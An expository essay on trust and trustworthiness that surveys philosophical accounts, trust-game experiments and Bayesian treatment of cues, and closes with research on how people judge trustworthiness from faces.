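# Judging whether an agent can be trusted: evidence of trustworthiness and first impressions from faces

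## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the attitude of someone who relies on another to do something and accepts the risk of being let down. People trust friends and doctors, and also strangers they know almost nothing about. Philosophers study what trust is and when it is reasonable, while economists and psychologists measure how much people trust others and what influences that trust.

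In *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006) describe how one of them was standing in a supermarket queue with a basket full of groceries and no wallet, and asked the man behind her to lend her $20. He gave her the money without asking any questions, along with his business card so that she could return it.

Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy someone seems to an observer, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Trustworthiness is a property of the person being observed. The two can differ, since a practised swindler seems trustworthy but is not, and a shifty-looking person may be perfectly honest. Whether the observer has good reason to trust someone is a separate question, which depends on the evidence. Suppose a man is deciding whether to lend money to a woman he has no record of. Her face, voice and clothes give him an impression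 at once, but he has little evidence that she will repay. Whether she will in fact repay depends on her, not on his impression or his evidence.

### Relying and trusting

Reliance is a broader notion than trust. The philosopher Richard Holton describes relying on something happening as planning on it happening, and many others have adopted this definition. In this sense, people rely on alarm clocks, chairs and the weather. Reliance doesn't require certainty, so someone who lends $20 can plan on getting it back while having some doubts.

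Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, which they identify by looking at what happens when things go wrong. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular habits. If Kant had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. They relied on him as they might have relied on a clock, whereas someone who trusts can be betrayed. On this view, a broken alarm clock betrays nobody, though there is a separate dispute about whether a machine could ever be more than a thing to rely on.

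The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Paul Faulkner's view, which draws a less firm line between trust and reliance. Faulkner uses "predictive trust" for relying on someone and believing that they will come through. In "affective trust", the truster also thinks that the other person ought to come through and will do so for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed. The distinction helps in interpreting experiments, because most of them can detect a prediction far more easily than a moral expectation.

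The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives three conditions that nearly all accounts share. The truster has to accept some vulnerability, has to rely on the other person to be competent to do the thing in question, and has to rely on them to be willing to do it. The vulnerability matters because precautions eat away at trust. If a father lets his daughter drive the car home and then secretly follows her the whole way, he is hardly trusting her any more. (Buying extra insurance beforehand seems compatible with trust, so the line is not a sharp one.)

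Competence and willingness also make a person trustworthy, and both are relative to a task. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. Someone might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. The borrower in the queue needed very little competence. She only had to have enough money at home and be organised enough not to lose the card. In other cases, competence includes knowing where the task ends. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter.

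### Does the motive matter?

Philosophers disagree about whether a trustworthy person's willingness to do what they are relied on to do must come from a particular motive. On risk-assessment views, any motive is enough. To trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, so a person who repays a debt out of fear of a scene is as trustworthy as one who repays it out of honesty. Critics object that this leaves no difference between trusting people and merely relying on them.

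In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the political scientist Hardin (2002) argues that the motive is a particular kind of self-interest. I trust you because you value our relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account: "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". This describes business partners and old friends well. It fits the supermarket example less well, because the borrower had no relationship with the man behind her and no obvious need of one. Hardin calls encapsulated interest one of the most important reasons for thinking someone trustworthy, but not the only one, so the stranger is more a case outside his account than a refutation of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more damaging example, a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in maintaining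 the relationship and serves most of their interests, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

Baier holds that trust is reliance on another person's good will towards the truster. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves, but they trust him only so far as they also count on him not to want them harmed. Her account explains betrayal, since someone who counted on good will and met with indifference has something to resent. But people seem able to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them. Holton also points out that relying on good will is not always trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her.

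Katherine Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives. She argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. She imagines a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work and lets her eat what is left over. She relies on the leftovers, but has no complaint if there are none one day. If the two had planned to eat together and he had told her what he would bring, she might reasonably feel betrayed. The loan fits this account because anyone who borrows money commits to returning it. Andrew Kirton objects that people can also trust someone to go against a commitment. In his counterexample, an enlisted sailor in the water after a shipwreck trusted his naval rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it.

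None of these accounts is generally accepted. Their disagreement is not a major obstacle to judging evidence, because they all require the person to be willing to do what the truster counts on, whatever the reason. But it does limit what conduct can prove, since the record looks the same whether a borrower repaid $20 out of good will or out of embarrassment.

### Good grounds and good luck

Trust is justified when the truster has good grounds for it. It is well-grounded, in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the other person is trustworthy. (The second term is a little misleading, since it has nothing to do with the truster's grounds.) Variations on the loan example show that trust can be both, only one, or neither.

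| | Well-grounded: the borrower is trustworthy | Not well-grounded: the borrower is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified: the lender has good grounds** | A colleague has repaid every earlier loan. The lender goes by that record, and she means to repay this one too. | A colleague has the same record but is about to move abroad and means to keep the money. The lender has no way of knowing. |
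| **Not justified: the lender lacks good grounds** | The lender knows nothing about a stranger and likes her face. She happens to be honest. | The lender knows nothing about a stranger and likes her face. She is a swindler. |

The lucky truster is in the lower left cell. He gets his money back, but this doesn't show that he can recognise honest people, because he would have lent to the swindler on the same grounds and the two loans look identical to him. If most people repay small loans, most of his loans will be repaid whatever he bases them on, and each repayment will seem to confirm his method. The table assumes that a likeable face is no evidence of honesty. If honest people have recognisably different faces, his grounds are better than they appear, and only data on faces and conduct can decide that.

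People often decide whether to trust strangers after only a glance. Baier describes looking around before entering a dark street or the stacks of a library, judging the few people there to be harmless, and going ahead. Usually nothing happens, so the judgement is rarely tested.

The outcome also doesn't reliably show whether trust was well-grounded. A trustworthy borrower may fail to repay because he loses the lender's business card, and an untrustworthy one may repay only because she runs into the lender the following week. Not all grounds for trusting someone are predictions about what they will do. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, hoping that being trusted will make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If it is justified, the justification is its likely effects rather than the teenager's record.

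### The trust game

To study trust in a laboratory, researchers need a situation where one person can take a risk on another and where they can measure the result. Most use a version of the investment game, now usually called the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995).

Two players who do not know each other receive $10 each. One, the sender, decides how much of her $10 to pass on, and the experimenter triples that sum. The other, the receiver, then decides how much, if anything, to give back. If the sender passes on X and the receiver returns Y, the sender finishes with 10 − X + Y dollars and the receiver with 10 + 3X − Y. Each dollar sent adds two dollars to the pair's total, so if the sender passes on all $10, their total rises from $20 to $40. Any return between $10 and $30 then leaves both with more than they started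 with.

Game theory predicts that if both players care only about their own money, the receiver will return nothing. The sender can work this out in advance, so she sends nothing, and both leave with $10. The design removes the usual reasons to cooperate, because the players meet only once and anonymously, so neither can build a reputation, sign a contract or punish the other.

Very few people played that way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a handbook page on the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 senders sent something and five sent the full $10. The average over all 32 was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers whose partner had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, while about as many returned more than their partner had sent. On average, senders lost about 50 cents. In a further round, the players first saw a summary of what the earlier pairs had done.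 Senders sent hardly more, but they now came out $1.10 ahead because receivers returned more. The statistical evidence for that increase is weak, but if the increase is real, the amount a person returns depends on the setting as well as on character.

Researchers commonly treat the amount sent in the trust game as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. But people may also send money because they like giving, even if they expect nothing back. To separate these motives, Ashraf and colleagues had 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States play several games each. One was a triple dictator game, in which the experimenter triples the gift, as in the trust game, but the recipient cannot send anything back. Out of 100 currency units, players gave 24 on average in that game and sent 45 in the trust game.

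Expectations mattered most. Demographic details, attitudes to risk and survey answers about trust together explained 15 per cent of the variation in the amounts sent. Adding the share that each sender expected back raised the figure to 58 per cent, and adding the gifts from the triple dictator game raised it only to 62 per cent. So the amount sent tracks a belief about the other player. Yet only 36 per cent of those who sent anything expected to make a profit, and 38 per cent expected to get back less than they had sent. Expecting a loss was realistic, since receivers returned 27 per cent of what they received and a sender needs a third to break even.

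The amount returned is harder to interpret, because a player who returns a lot may be someone who shares with anybody. Receivers who had split the money equally in an ordinary dictator game returned about 15 percentage points more than those who had kept it all. Ashraf and colleagues found that this general kindness accounted for most of the variation in returns that they could explain, while repaying the sender's trust played a comparatively small part.

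By design, the game leaves out much of what matters outside the laboratory. Returning money takes no skill, so the game measures willingness but not competence, which is the main concern when choosing a surgeon. The receiver has promised nothing, so by Hawley's standard the sender may not be trusting the receiver at all, only taking a chance. The players also have no shared history and no future dealings. This simplicity is useful for studying faces, because an experimenter can add a photograph of the receiver, change nothing else, and see whether the sender sends more.

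### Why agreement about a face is not accuracy

Consensus is agreement among observers, while accuracy is agreement between their judgement and what the person goes on to do. Suppose a hundred people look at photographs of ten borrowers and all pick the same five as trustworthy. Their consensus is complete. If three of those five repay their loans and three of the other five do too, the repayment rate is 60 per cent in both groups and the judgements have no accuracy. A lender who relied on the faces would have done no better than one who chose borrowers at random.

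Observers can agree about whether a face looks trustworthy and all be wrong, because they are looking at the same picture and may have grown up with the same ideas about what an honest person looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that social stereotypes strongly influence whom people trust and distrust, and a stereotype that everyone shares produces agreement whether or not it is accurate. Adding more observers does not solve this problem, because averaging their ratings cancels out individual errors but not the error they share.

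Observers who disagree widely cannot all be good judges, because when two people disagree about whether a borrower will repay, at least one of them is mistaken. Agreement is therefore necessary, though not sufficient, for everyone to be right.

A test of accuracy therefore needs a measure of conduct that is independent of anyone's impression of the face, such as whether the borrower repaid or how much the receiver returned in a trust game. A study that checks one group's ratings against another's measures only whether raters agree.

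## What counts as evidence that someone can be trusted

Hardin, who explains trust by encapsulated interest, also describes how a rational person comes to trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that she roughly estimates how likely the other person is to prove trustworthy in the circumstances, and corrects the estimate as new evidence comes in. Her grounds can include past experience of similar people and knowledge of the social pressures that will keep this person honest. People don't calculate such estimates in everyday life, but probability theory has an exact rule for correcting them, and working through it shows which observations are evidence of trustworthiness and which only look like it.

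### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that someone is honest are the chance that she is honest divided by the chance that she is not, so a chance of 75 per cent makes odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

A cue is an observable feature that people use to infer trustworthiness. Its likelihood ratio is the share of trustworthy people who show it divided by the share of untrustworthy people who show it.

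Suppose a hundred strangers ask for a loan, and fifty of them are honest. Thirty of the honest ones offer their phone number without prompting, and so do ten of the dishonest ones. The likelihood ratio is 60 per cent divided by 20 per cent, or 3, so an offer raises the odds that a stranger is honest from 1:1 to 3:1. Counting gives the same answer, since thirty of the forty people who offer a number are honest. Not offering a number is also evidence, because only twenty of the sixty people who don't offer one are honest, which lowers the odds to 1:2.

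Both halves of this ratio matter, but people easily overlook one. If nearly all honest borrowers look the lender in the eye and nearly all swindlers do too, the ratio is about 1 and the lender learns almost nothing from eye contact.

### How much evidence is enough

How sure a person needs to be before trusting depends on what she stands to gain and lose. In a simple version of the trust game, the sender either keeps her 10 dollars or passes them all to a partner, in which case the experimenter triples them to 30. An honest partner returns 15 dollars and a dishonest one returns nothing. If p is the chance that the partner is honest, the sender gets back 15p on average. Sending gains her money on average only if 15p is more than 10, so p has to exceed two thirds, which is odds of 2 to 1. In general, p has to exceed the amount sent divided by the amount an honest partner returns. If honest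 partners returned 20 dollars, p would have to exceed only one half.

Whether a cue is strong enough therefore depends on how many people are honest to begin with.

| Partners who are honest | Odds before any cue | Likelihood ratio needed for sending to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1 to 4 | above 8 |
| 50 per cent | 1 to 1 | above 2 |
| 60 per cent | 3 to 2 | above 1.33 |
| 80 per cent | 4 to 1 | above 0.5 |

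In the last row the sender should send anyway, unless she sees something that cuts the odds by half or more.

By this calculation, weak cues seldom affect whether a sender should trust her partner. If 60 per cent of honest partners and 50 per cent of dishonest ones show a cue, its presence multiplies the odds that a partner is honest by 1.2 and its absence multiplies them by 0.8. Seeing the cue can persuade a sender to trust only if she already put the chance of honesty at 62.5 per cent or more, and its absence can dissuade her only if she put it below about 71 per cent. A sender whose initial estimate falls outside that range should make the same decision with or without the cue.

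The calculation assumes that the sender cares only about her average winnings. On that assumption, the man in the supermarket queue should never have lent his $20, because the best he could hope for was to get $20 back. Presumably he valued helping. In *Introduction*, a survey of the literature, the philosopher Dormandy (2020) argues for this reason against the narrow evidential constraint, the view that it is rational to trust someone to do something only if the evidence on balance suggests that she will do it. Someone hanging from a cliff may reasonably trust his worst enemy to pull him up, even if he thinks she will probably let him fall, because he will certainly fall otherwise. Under Dormandy's alternative, the broad evidential constraint, whether trust is rational also depends on how much the truster values each outcome and what else he could do. The two-thirds threshold applies the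 broad constraint to a sender who values only her average winnings.

### Kinds of evidence

A record of past conduct is usually the best evidence available. Suppose, for illustration, that honest people repay 95 per cent of small loans and forget the rest, while dishonest people repay half. Each repayment then has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 50, or 1.9, so three in a row multiply the odds that the borrower is honest by nearly 7. A single default has a ratio of 5 to 50, or 0.1, which more than cancels the three repayments.

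Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the repayments are independent, meaning that a dishonest person who has repaid once is no more likely than before to repay again. This assumption fails if, for example, half of dishonest borrowers never repay and the other half repay every small loan because they plan to default on a large one later. The first repayment still has a ratio of 1.9, since it rules out everyone who never repays. But any dishonest borrower who has repaid once will repay every other small loan too, so the lender learns nothing useful from further small repayments.

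Incentives affect both honest and dishonest people. A borrower who has left her passport as security has a reason to repay even if she is dishonest. The security makes the loan safer, but it also makes repayment weaker evidence of her honesty, because a dishonest borrower would also be more likely to repay. The strongest evidence of character comes from occasions when she could have kept the money without anyone finding out, and these are the hardest to observe.

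According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers list things that can justify trust, including the other person's social role and the social or political climate. A role is good evidence to the extent that somebody keeps unsuitable people out of it. Patients trust surgeons they have never met because a medical school and a hospital have already assessed those surgeons. Reputation also depends on other people's observations. Five neighbours' reports that a man repays his loans count as five pieces of evidence if each neighbour lent him money and got it back, but as one at most if they all heard the same story from his cousin.

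The social climate affects how likely a person is to be trustworthy, even before we have any cues about that person. Tony Coady holds that people should by default trust what others tell them, whatever the climate. Karen Jones thinks the right default depends on the climate and the matter at hand. If a default is an estimate of how many people are honest, Jones must be right, because that proportion varies from place to place. For instance, untrustworthiness is common between two groups when one oppresses the other. Coady would probably reply that his default is an entitlement to trust, not an estimate.

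Demeanour covers tone of voice, bearing, expression and the way someone answers a question. The truster can observe it at once, even in strangers, about whom they often know nothing else. It is also the kind of evidence the other person can control most.

### Cues that anyone can copy

Suppose 60 per cent of honest people have a firm handshake and 20 per cent of dishonest people do. Senders who start at even odds that a receiver is honest move to 3 to 1 after a firm handshake, so they send their money. A dishonest receiver keeps all 30 dollars, and learning to shake hands firmly takes him almost no effort. As more dishonest people learn, the likelihood ratio falls. Once 30 per cent of them have a firm handshake, the ratio is 2 and senders only break even. If any more learn, senders do better to ignore handshakes, and a firm handshake no longer helps the honest people who always had one.

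Biologists face the same problem in explaining how cooperation could evolve. Cooperators would do well if they could recognise one another by a visible mark, which Richard Dawkins imagined as a green beard, and help only those who had it. The arrangement fails if some individuals have the beard but no inclination to help, because they receive help and give none. Biologists have found few likely examples in nature.

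A dishonest person may be willing to pay more for a persuasive cue than an honest one. In the game above, an honest receiver who returns 15 of her 30 dollars gains 15, while a dishonest one who returns nothing gains 30. So the dishonest receiver would pay up to twice as much for a cue that persuaded the sender. An expensive cue keeps swindlers out only if the expense is a greater burden on them than on honest people. An expensively fitted jeweller's shop can meet this condition because it pays for itself over years of returning customers, and a jeweller who sells glass as diamonds won't keep customers that long.

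The anthropologist Cronk points out in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* that some honest signals are not costly, and that some of the costs people bear in signalling have nothing to do with keeping the signal honest. Three studies of how people signal commitment, run by the Czech research laboratory LEVYNA with more than 2,200 participants, also count against judging a signal by its cost. Under time pressure, costly signals separated cooperators from selfish people more clearly, but they did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had more time, cooperators were more likely to choose low-cost signals, and these better predicted behaviour in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot.

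### Blushing

Involuntary behaviour might be harder to copy. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Frank (1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in dealings that require trust.

Frank uses this to explain why a self-interested person might want a conscience. In the trust game, a conscience costs the receiver 15 dollars, because she returns money she could have kept. But if senders can tell that she has one, they send her the money and she ends up 15 dollars ahead, whereas a receiver who visibly lacks one gets nothing. This works only if guilt governs what people do, the face reveals the guilt, and other people can read the face.

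Frank's mechanism is much more useful among acquaintances than among strangers, because the absence of a blush is stronger evidence of honesty when the speaker is known to blush. Suppose a woman blushes at 80 per cent of her lies and 10 per cent of her true statements. For a friend who knows this, a promise without a blush has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 20, or 4.5. A stranger doesn't know whether she blushes at all. If only one person in five blushes like this and the others never blush, 98 per cent of true statements come without a blush, but so do 84 per cent of lies. The ratio for the stranger is therefore less than 1.2. The people who never blush also include liars who feel no guilt.

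Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, ask how much of Frank's theory still holds if one rejects the game theory on which he built it. Frank uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. One difficulty is that if a player's feelings count towards her payoff, and defecting would make her miserable with guilt, she does not do better by defecting and so is not in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a serious problem for the claim that emotions solve the dilemma, but less of one for the claim that they are evidence of trustworthiness, because her partner still needs to know whether she would feel the guilt.

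People do seem able to predict, to some extent, whether someone will cooperate. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let participants interact for a short time before a prisoner's dilemma, which they knew was coming, and found that they predicted one another's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies and reanalysed the data from all known replications, and the combined results confirmed the original finding. This is a harder test than most because the participants had a reason to deceive each other. But predictions can be better than chance even when the likelihood ratio is only a little above 1, and participants could also have used cues other than involuntary expressions, such as what people said they would do.

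How much emotion people show may matter more than whether it is pleasant. *Emotional Expressivity as a Signal of Cooperation* compared how cooperators and non-cooperators responded to unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Cooperators showed more emotion, and not only positive emotion. The researchers speculate that expressiveness is a more reliable signal than positive emotion alone. Although the study didn't film swindlers, that would make sense, since a swindler has more reason to practise smiling than looking annoyed.

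Being hard to fake can help a cue remain informative, but only if the cue is connected to conduct in the first place. Facial structure is hard to fake, yet *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* cites research that finds limited value in judgements based on faces.

### Does the truster have to know the reasons?

Likelihood ratios are facts about the world, and a truster may not know them. Philosophers disagree about whether his trust can still be justified. Internalists such as Hardin hold that the reasons that make trust rational must be available to the truster. This agrees with common sense, at least when the stakes are high. A father who leaves his child with a babysitter should be able to say why he thinks the child will be safe.

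Baier thinks the reasons for trusting someone are usually too many and too varied for anyone to survey. People respond to body language, or to a long and complicated history of trusting others, without being able to say what they are responding to. Philip Pettit describes a reason that works only if the truster doesn't consciously rely on it. People like to be well thought of, and trust is a sign of esteem, so they tend to live up to it. But a truster who consciously counted on this would be exploiting the other person's vanity, and on many accounts that would no longer be trust.

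Such cases lead some philosophers, including Carolyn McLeod, to reliabilism. On this view, trust is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the truster knows that the process is reliable. Imagine two shopkeepers who give credit to strangers when they have a good feeling about them. The first one's feeling is right nine times out of ten and the second one's is no better than chance, but neither has kept count or can explain the feeling. Reliabilists hold that only the first is justified in trusting her customers, while internalists have to treat the two alike.

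The reliabilist's verdict is attractive to anyone who knows the two success rates. It is less helpful to the shopkeepers, who must decide whether to keep relying on their feelings. Those feelings are hard to check because the shopkeepers learn only whether the customers they accept pay, and never whether the people they turned away would have paid.

Unexamined feelings can also be prejudices. The subtle influences that Baier describes include what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls oppressive biases. The encyclopedia objects that externalist theories, such as reliabilism, give people no reason to reflect on these biases. Naomi Scheman and Jason D'Cruz recommend deliberately correcting for distrust that follows a stereotype, which nobody can do without asking where the distrust came from. A reliabilist can correctly answer that prejudice is an unreliable process and therefore doesn't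 justify anything, but the prejudiced person can discover this only by looking at his reasons.

Miranda Fricker's account of testimony falls somewhere between the two positions. As Dormandy explains it, a hearer can simply perceive a speaker as trustworthy, and he needs no other evidence as long as this impression comes from his intellectual virtues, which requires that his impressions be well trained. The impression gives him a reason that he is aware of but doesn't have to argue for.

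Baier proposes another test, which trust fails if the relationship would not survive one party learning what the other relies on to keep it going. The sexist employer fails this test because he has to hide his motive. The test is externalist, since trusters usually cannot apply it without ceasing to trust. It identifies trust that depends on concealment, but by itself it does not estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan.

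When the risk is small and people get quick feedback, reliability seems to be all that matters. As the risk grows, the internalist demand becomes more reasonable, because a truster who cannot examine the process has no protection if it is a bad one.

### Reasons that are not evidence

People also trust for reasons that have little to do with whether the other person will do what they are trusted to do. A patient in an emergency room may trust the doctor because doing so keeps him calm. A woman may trust her brother because they could not have a loving relationship otherwise. Philosophers call the rationality of such trust end-directed, as opposed to truth-directed.

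Pamela Hieronymi objects that the usefulness of trusting someone has no bearing on whether that person is trustworthy. If a millionaire offered a lender $1,000 to believe that a borrower was honest, the borrower would be no more honest. Hieronymi holds that full trust involves believing that the other person will come through, so therapeutic trust, such as a parent trusting a teenager in order to make her more responsible, falls short of full trust. She supports this with a case that Dormandy retells. You accept a friend's invitation to dinner and then receive another for the same evening. Your friend hears about it, assumes that you won't come to his dinner, and is pleasantly surprised when you do. You have some cause to be dismayed, because his surprise shows that he didn't trust you.

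The example is convincing for friends and dinners. But Richard Holton argues that people can decide to trust, though they cannot decide to believe, and a father who leaves his daughter in charge of the house for the weekend does seem to have decided something. He may even think she will probably wreck the place. In Dormandy's treatment of the case, he still needs evidence, but mainly about whether leaving her in charge is the best way to teach her. The trust game can include a benefit of this kind. If the sender gains the equivalent of 4 dollars from the act of trusting, whatever comes back, the break-even chance of honesty falls from two thirds to 40 per cent. The benefit lowers the chance of honesty the sender needs, but doesn't change the sender's estimate of how likely honesty is. So Hieronymi can be right about belief and the father can still be rational.

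Victoria McGeer disagrees with Hieronymi more directly. She thinks trust is most substantial when it goes beyond the available evidence, because it then expresses hope, which can inspire the other person to live up to it. Suppose a receiver has a 50 per cent chance of returning the 15 dollars to a sender who seems wary, and a 70 per cent chance of returning them to one who trusts her wholeheartedly. The wholehearted sender then gets back 10.50 dollars on average and makes a profit, while the wary one gets back 7.50 and makes a loss. But the sender then has a truth-directed reason to trust, namely that this receiver responds well to trust, and that can be tested like any other prediction. Ashraf and colleagues studied students playing anonymously for small sums, and found that repaying the sender's trust accounted for only a small part of what receivers returned. A daughter may respond more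 strongly to her father's trust than a student does to a stranger's, but the study didn't test this.

Faulkner's affective trust is the hardest case to reduce to evidence. By depending on someone, the truster gives her a reason to come through, so his trust helps to create its own justification. The reason concerns what she ought to do, and he need not have gathered any evidence about what she will do. But a swindler is given the same reason and ignores it. A lender depends on honest and dishonest borrowers alike, so his dependence cannot help him tell them apart. He still needs some indication that this borrower tends to respond to that reason. Dormandy reports a similar complaint about theories of testimony on which a hearer's trust is itself evidence that the speaker is trustworthy. Critics say that these theories allow vicious bootstrapping, in which the hearer justifies his trust by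 trusting.

*The Value of Trust* distinguishes trust that follows the evidence from trust that goes beyond it, and the book it appears in argues that trust should normally follow the evidence. The exceptions mostly involve people who already have a relationship and want to protect it or to help form someone's character. A lender dealing with a stranger has neither of these reasons, so apart from a wish to be helpful, he has to base his trust on evidence.

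### Why trust resists contrary evidence

People who trust often revise their beliefs less readily than Hardin's truster, who updates whenever she learns something new. Judith Baker observes that a person who trusts a friend may go on believing in his innocence despite evidence of guilt, and Jones holds that trust makes people resistant to evidence against those they trust. Faulkner goes further and says that trust "can demonstrate a wilful insensitivity to the evidence" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thinks that if you need evidence before you believe someone will do something, you don't really trust him to do it.

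Some of this resistance follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose you have known a friend long enough to put the odds that he is honest at 99 to 1, and then someone accuses him of theft. If accusations like this one are ten times as common against dishonest people as against honest ones, the odds drop to about 10 to 1, which is still a 91 per cent chance that he is honest, far above the two-thirds threshold. The same accusation against a stranger would lower the chance that he is honest from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent, so people can apply the same rule and still trust the friend but not the stranger.

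Trust also changes how people interpret evidence. Someone who trusts her brother may decide that the witness was mistaken or that the missing money has an innocent explanation. Each explanation may be reasonable on its own. But suppose she starts with odds of 99 to 1 that he is honest, and five people who do not know each other accuse him. If each accusation is three times as likely if he is dishonest, together they divide the odds by 243, to about 2 to 5. If she explains away each accusation separately, her odds will still be 99 to 1 after the fifth.

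Trusting someone is a reason not to go looking for evidence about him, but it is no reason to disregard evidence that turns up on its own. Searching a friend's pockets is incompatible with trusting him, and Baier compares trust to a fragile plant that may not survive having its roots inspected. Critics of Hardin object that a person who stays open to contrary evidence trusts only partially, since complete trust has no such openness. In terms of the rule, complete trust would be a probability of 100 per cent, which no evidence can lower. Very few people have earned that much trust, and most relationships manage with less.

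Mistaken distrust can be harder to correct than mistaken trust. A lender who trusts a swindler finds out when the money doesn't come back, but one who refuses an honest stranger never sees the repayment that would have changed his mind. If early bad luck leads every lender to distrust the stranger, they may go on refusing him for good.

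## How people form an impression of trustworthiness from a face

Psychologists study these impressions by showing people photographs or computer-generated faces one at a time and asking how trustworthy each face looks. Researchers can use the ratings to learn what makes a face look trustworthy, but not whether the impression is correct.

### How long it takes

Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, tested how briefly someone can see a face and still form an impression of it. Each of their five experiments dealt with one trait: attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence or aggressiveness. Participants rated unfamiliar faces after seeing them for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds, and the researchers correlated these ratings with ratings made without a time limit. A correlation is 0 if two sets of ratings are unrelated, 1 if they match perfectly, and negative if one falls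 as the other rises.

Ratings made after 100 milliseconds already correlated highly with those made without a time limit, and more time did not significantly increase the correlation for any of the five traits. When exposure rose from 100 to 500 milliseconds, participants judged the faces more harshly, answered faster and felt more confident. From 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, judgements and response times stayed much the same, with one exception, but confidence kept rising for some traits. Willis and Todorov suggest that the extra time may simply boost confidence, although longer looks also led to more differentiated impressions. So a lender who feels surer of his first opinion after looking longer at a stranger's face has not necessarily seen anything that supports it.

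People can form an impression of trustworthiness from a face in less than 100 milliseconds. In 2009, Todorov, Pakrashi and Oosterhof found that ratings of trustworthiness made after 33 milliseconds corresponded somewhat with unhurried ratings, and that the match improved with exposures of up to 167 milliseconds. *Facial First Impressions of Partner Preference Traits* (South Palomares and Young, 2017) describes that result and reports a similar one. Thirty students saw everyday photographs from the internet for 33, 100 or 500 milliseconds. Each photograph was immediately followed by a scrambled version with the same colours and brightness, to stop any further processing of the face. Even at 33 milliseconds, the students' ratings of trustworthiness matched other people's unhurried ratings better than chance. The match was somewhat better at 100 milliseconds but did not improve further at 500.

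South Palomares and Young point out that some students may have missed some of the faces shown for 33 milliseconds, which would also weaken the match. The photographs also varied in expression, so students may have been responding partly to smiles.

In all these experiments, the researchers asked participants for a judgement. Swe, Palermo and colleagues note that psychologists assume people process trustworthiness implicitly, although the great majority of studies have used only explicit ratings. Some evidence supports the assumption. *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions* (Over and Cook, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants had to ignore a speaker's face and judge only the voice, but the face still influenced their impression of the speaker's character.

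### Two dimensions behind many traits

People who think a face looks trustworthy tend to think well of it in other ways too. Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) wanted to know how many separate judgements people make about a face. In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, they found a correlation of 0.79 between how trustworthy and how attractive a face looked.

They first asked 55 students to write down whatever came to mind about the people in 66 photographs, all with neutral expressions and grey T-shirts. The students produced 1,134 descriptions, 68 per cent of which fell under fourteen traits. Another 327 people then rated the faces on these traits and on dominance, with each group rating one trait. Raters agreed very little about two of the traits, so the analysis used the other thirteen.

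Oosterhof and Todorov used principal component analysis, a method that replaces many correlated measures with a few uncorrelated ones. The first component is the weighted sum of the trait ratings that accounts for as much of the variation between faces as possible, and each later component accounts for as much as possible of what remains. The first accounted for 63.3 per cent of the variation and the second for 18.3 per cent. The third accounted for less than 6 per cent and had no clear meaning.

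Every favourable trait raised a face's score on the first component and every unfavourable one lowered it, so Oosterhof and Todorov called it valence, or how good or bad the person seems overall. They called the second component dominance because it depended most on ratings of dominance, aggressiveness and confidence. They then repeated the analysis without the trustworthiness and dominance ratings, so that they could compare each with components it had not helped to create. Trustworthiness correlated 0.92 with valence and −0.10 with the second component. Dominance correlated 0.87 with the second component and −0.20 with valence.

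A rating of how trustworthy a face looks is very nearly a rating of how good the person seems in general. Trust usually concerns a particular task, but a face gives much the same impression whatever the task. Observers can judge more specific traits when the situation calls for it. Oosterhof and Todorov mention elections, where voters say they care most about competence. Ratings of how competent candidates look predict who wins, but ratings of how trustworthy they look do not.

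### A model that generates faces

Oosterhof and Todorov also built a computer model that can make a face look more or less trustworthy. It uses laser scans of real heads and describes the shape of any face by 50 numbers. They generated 300 random faces with neutral expressions and asked 29 people to rate them for trustworthiness and 25 others to rate them for dominance. From the average ratings they calculated the combination of changes to the 50 numbers that best changed how trustworthy a face looked. With this combination as a direction d, a new face is easy to make:

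new face = original face + k × d

A positive k makes the face look more trustworthy and a negative k makes it look less so. The change affects the whole face at once, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether the eyes or the mouth matters more.

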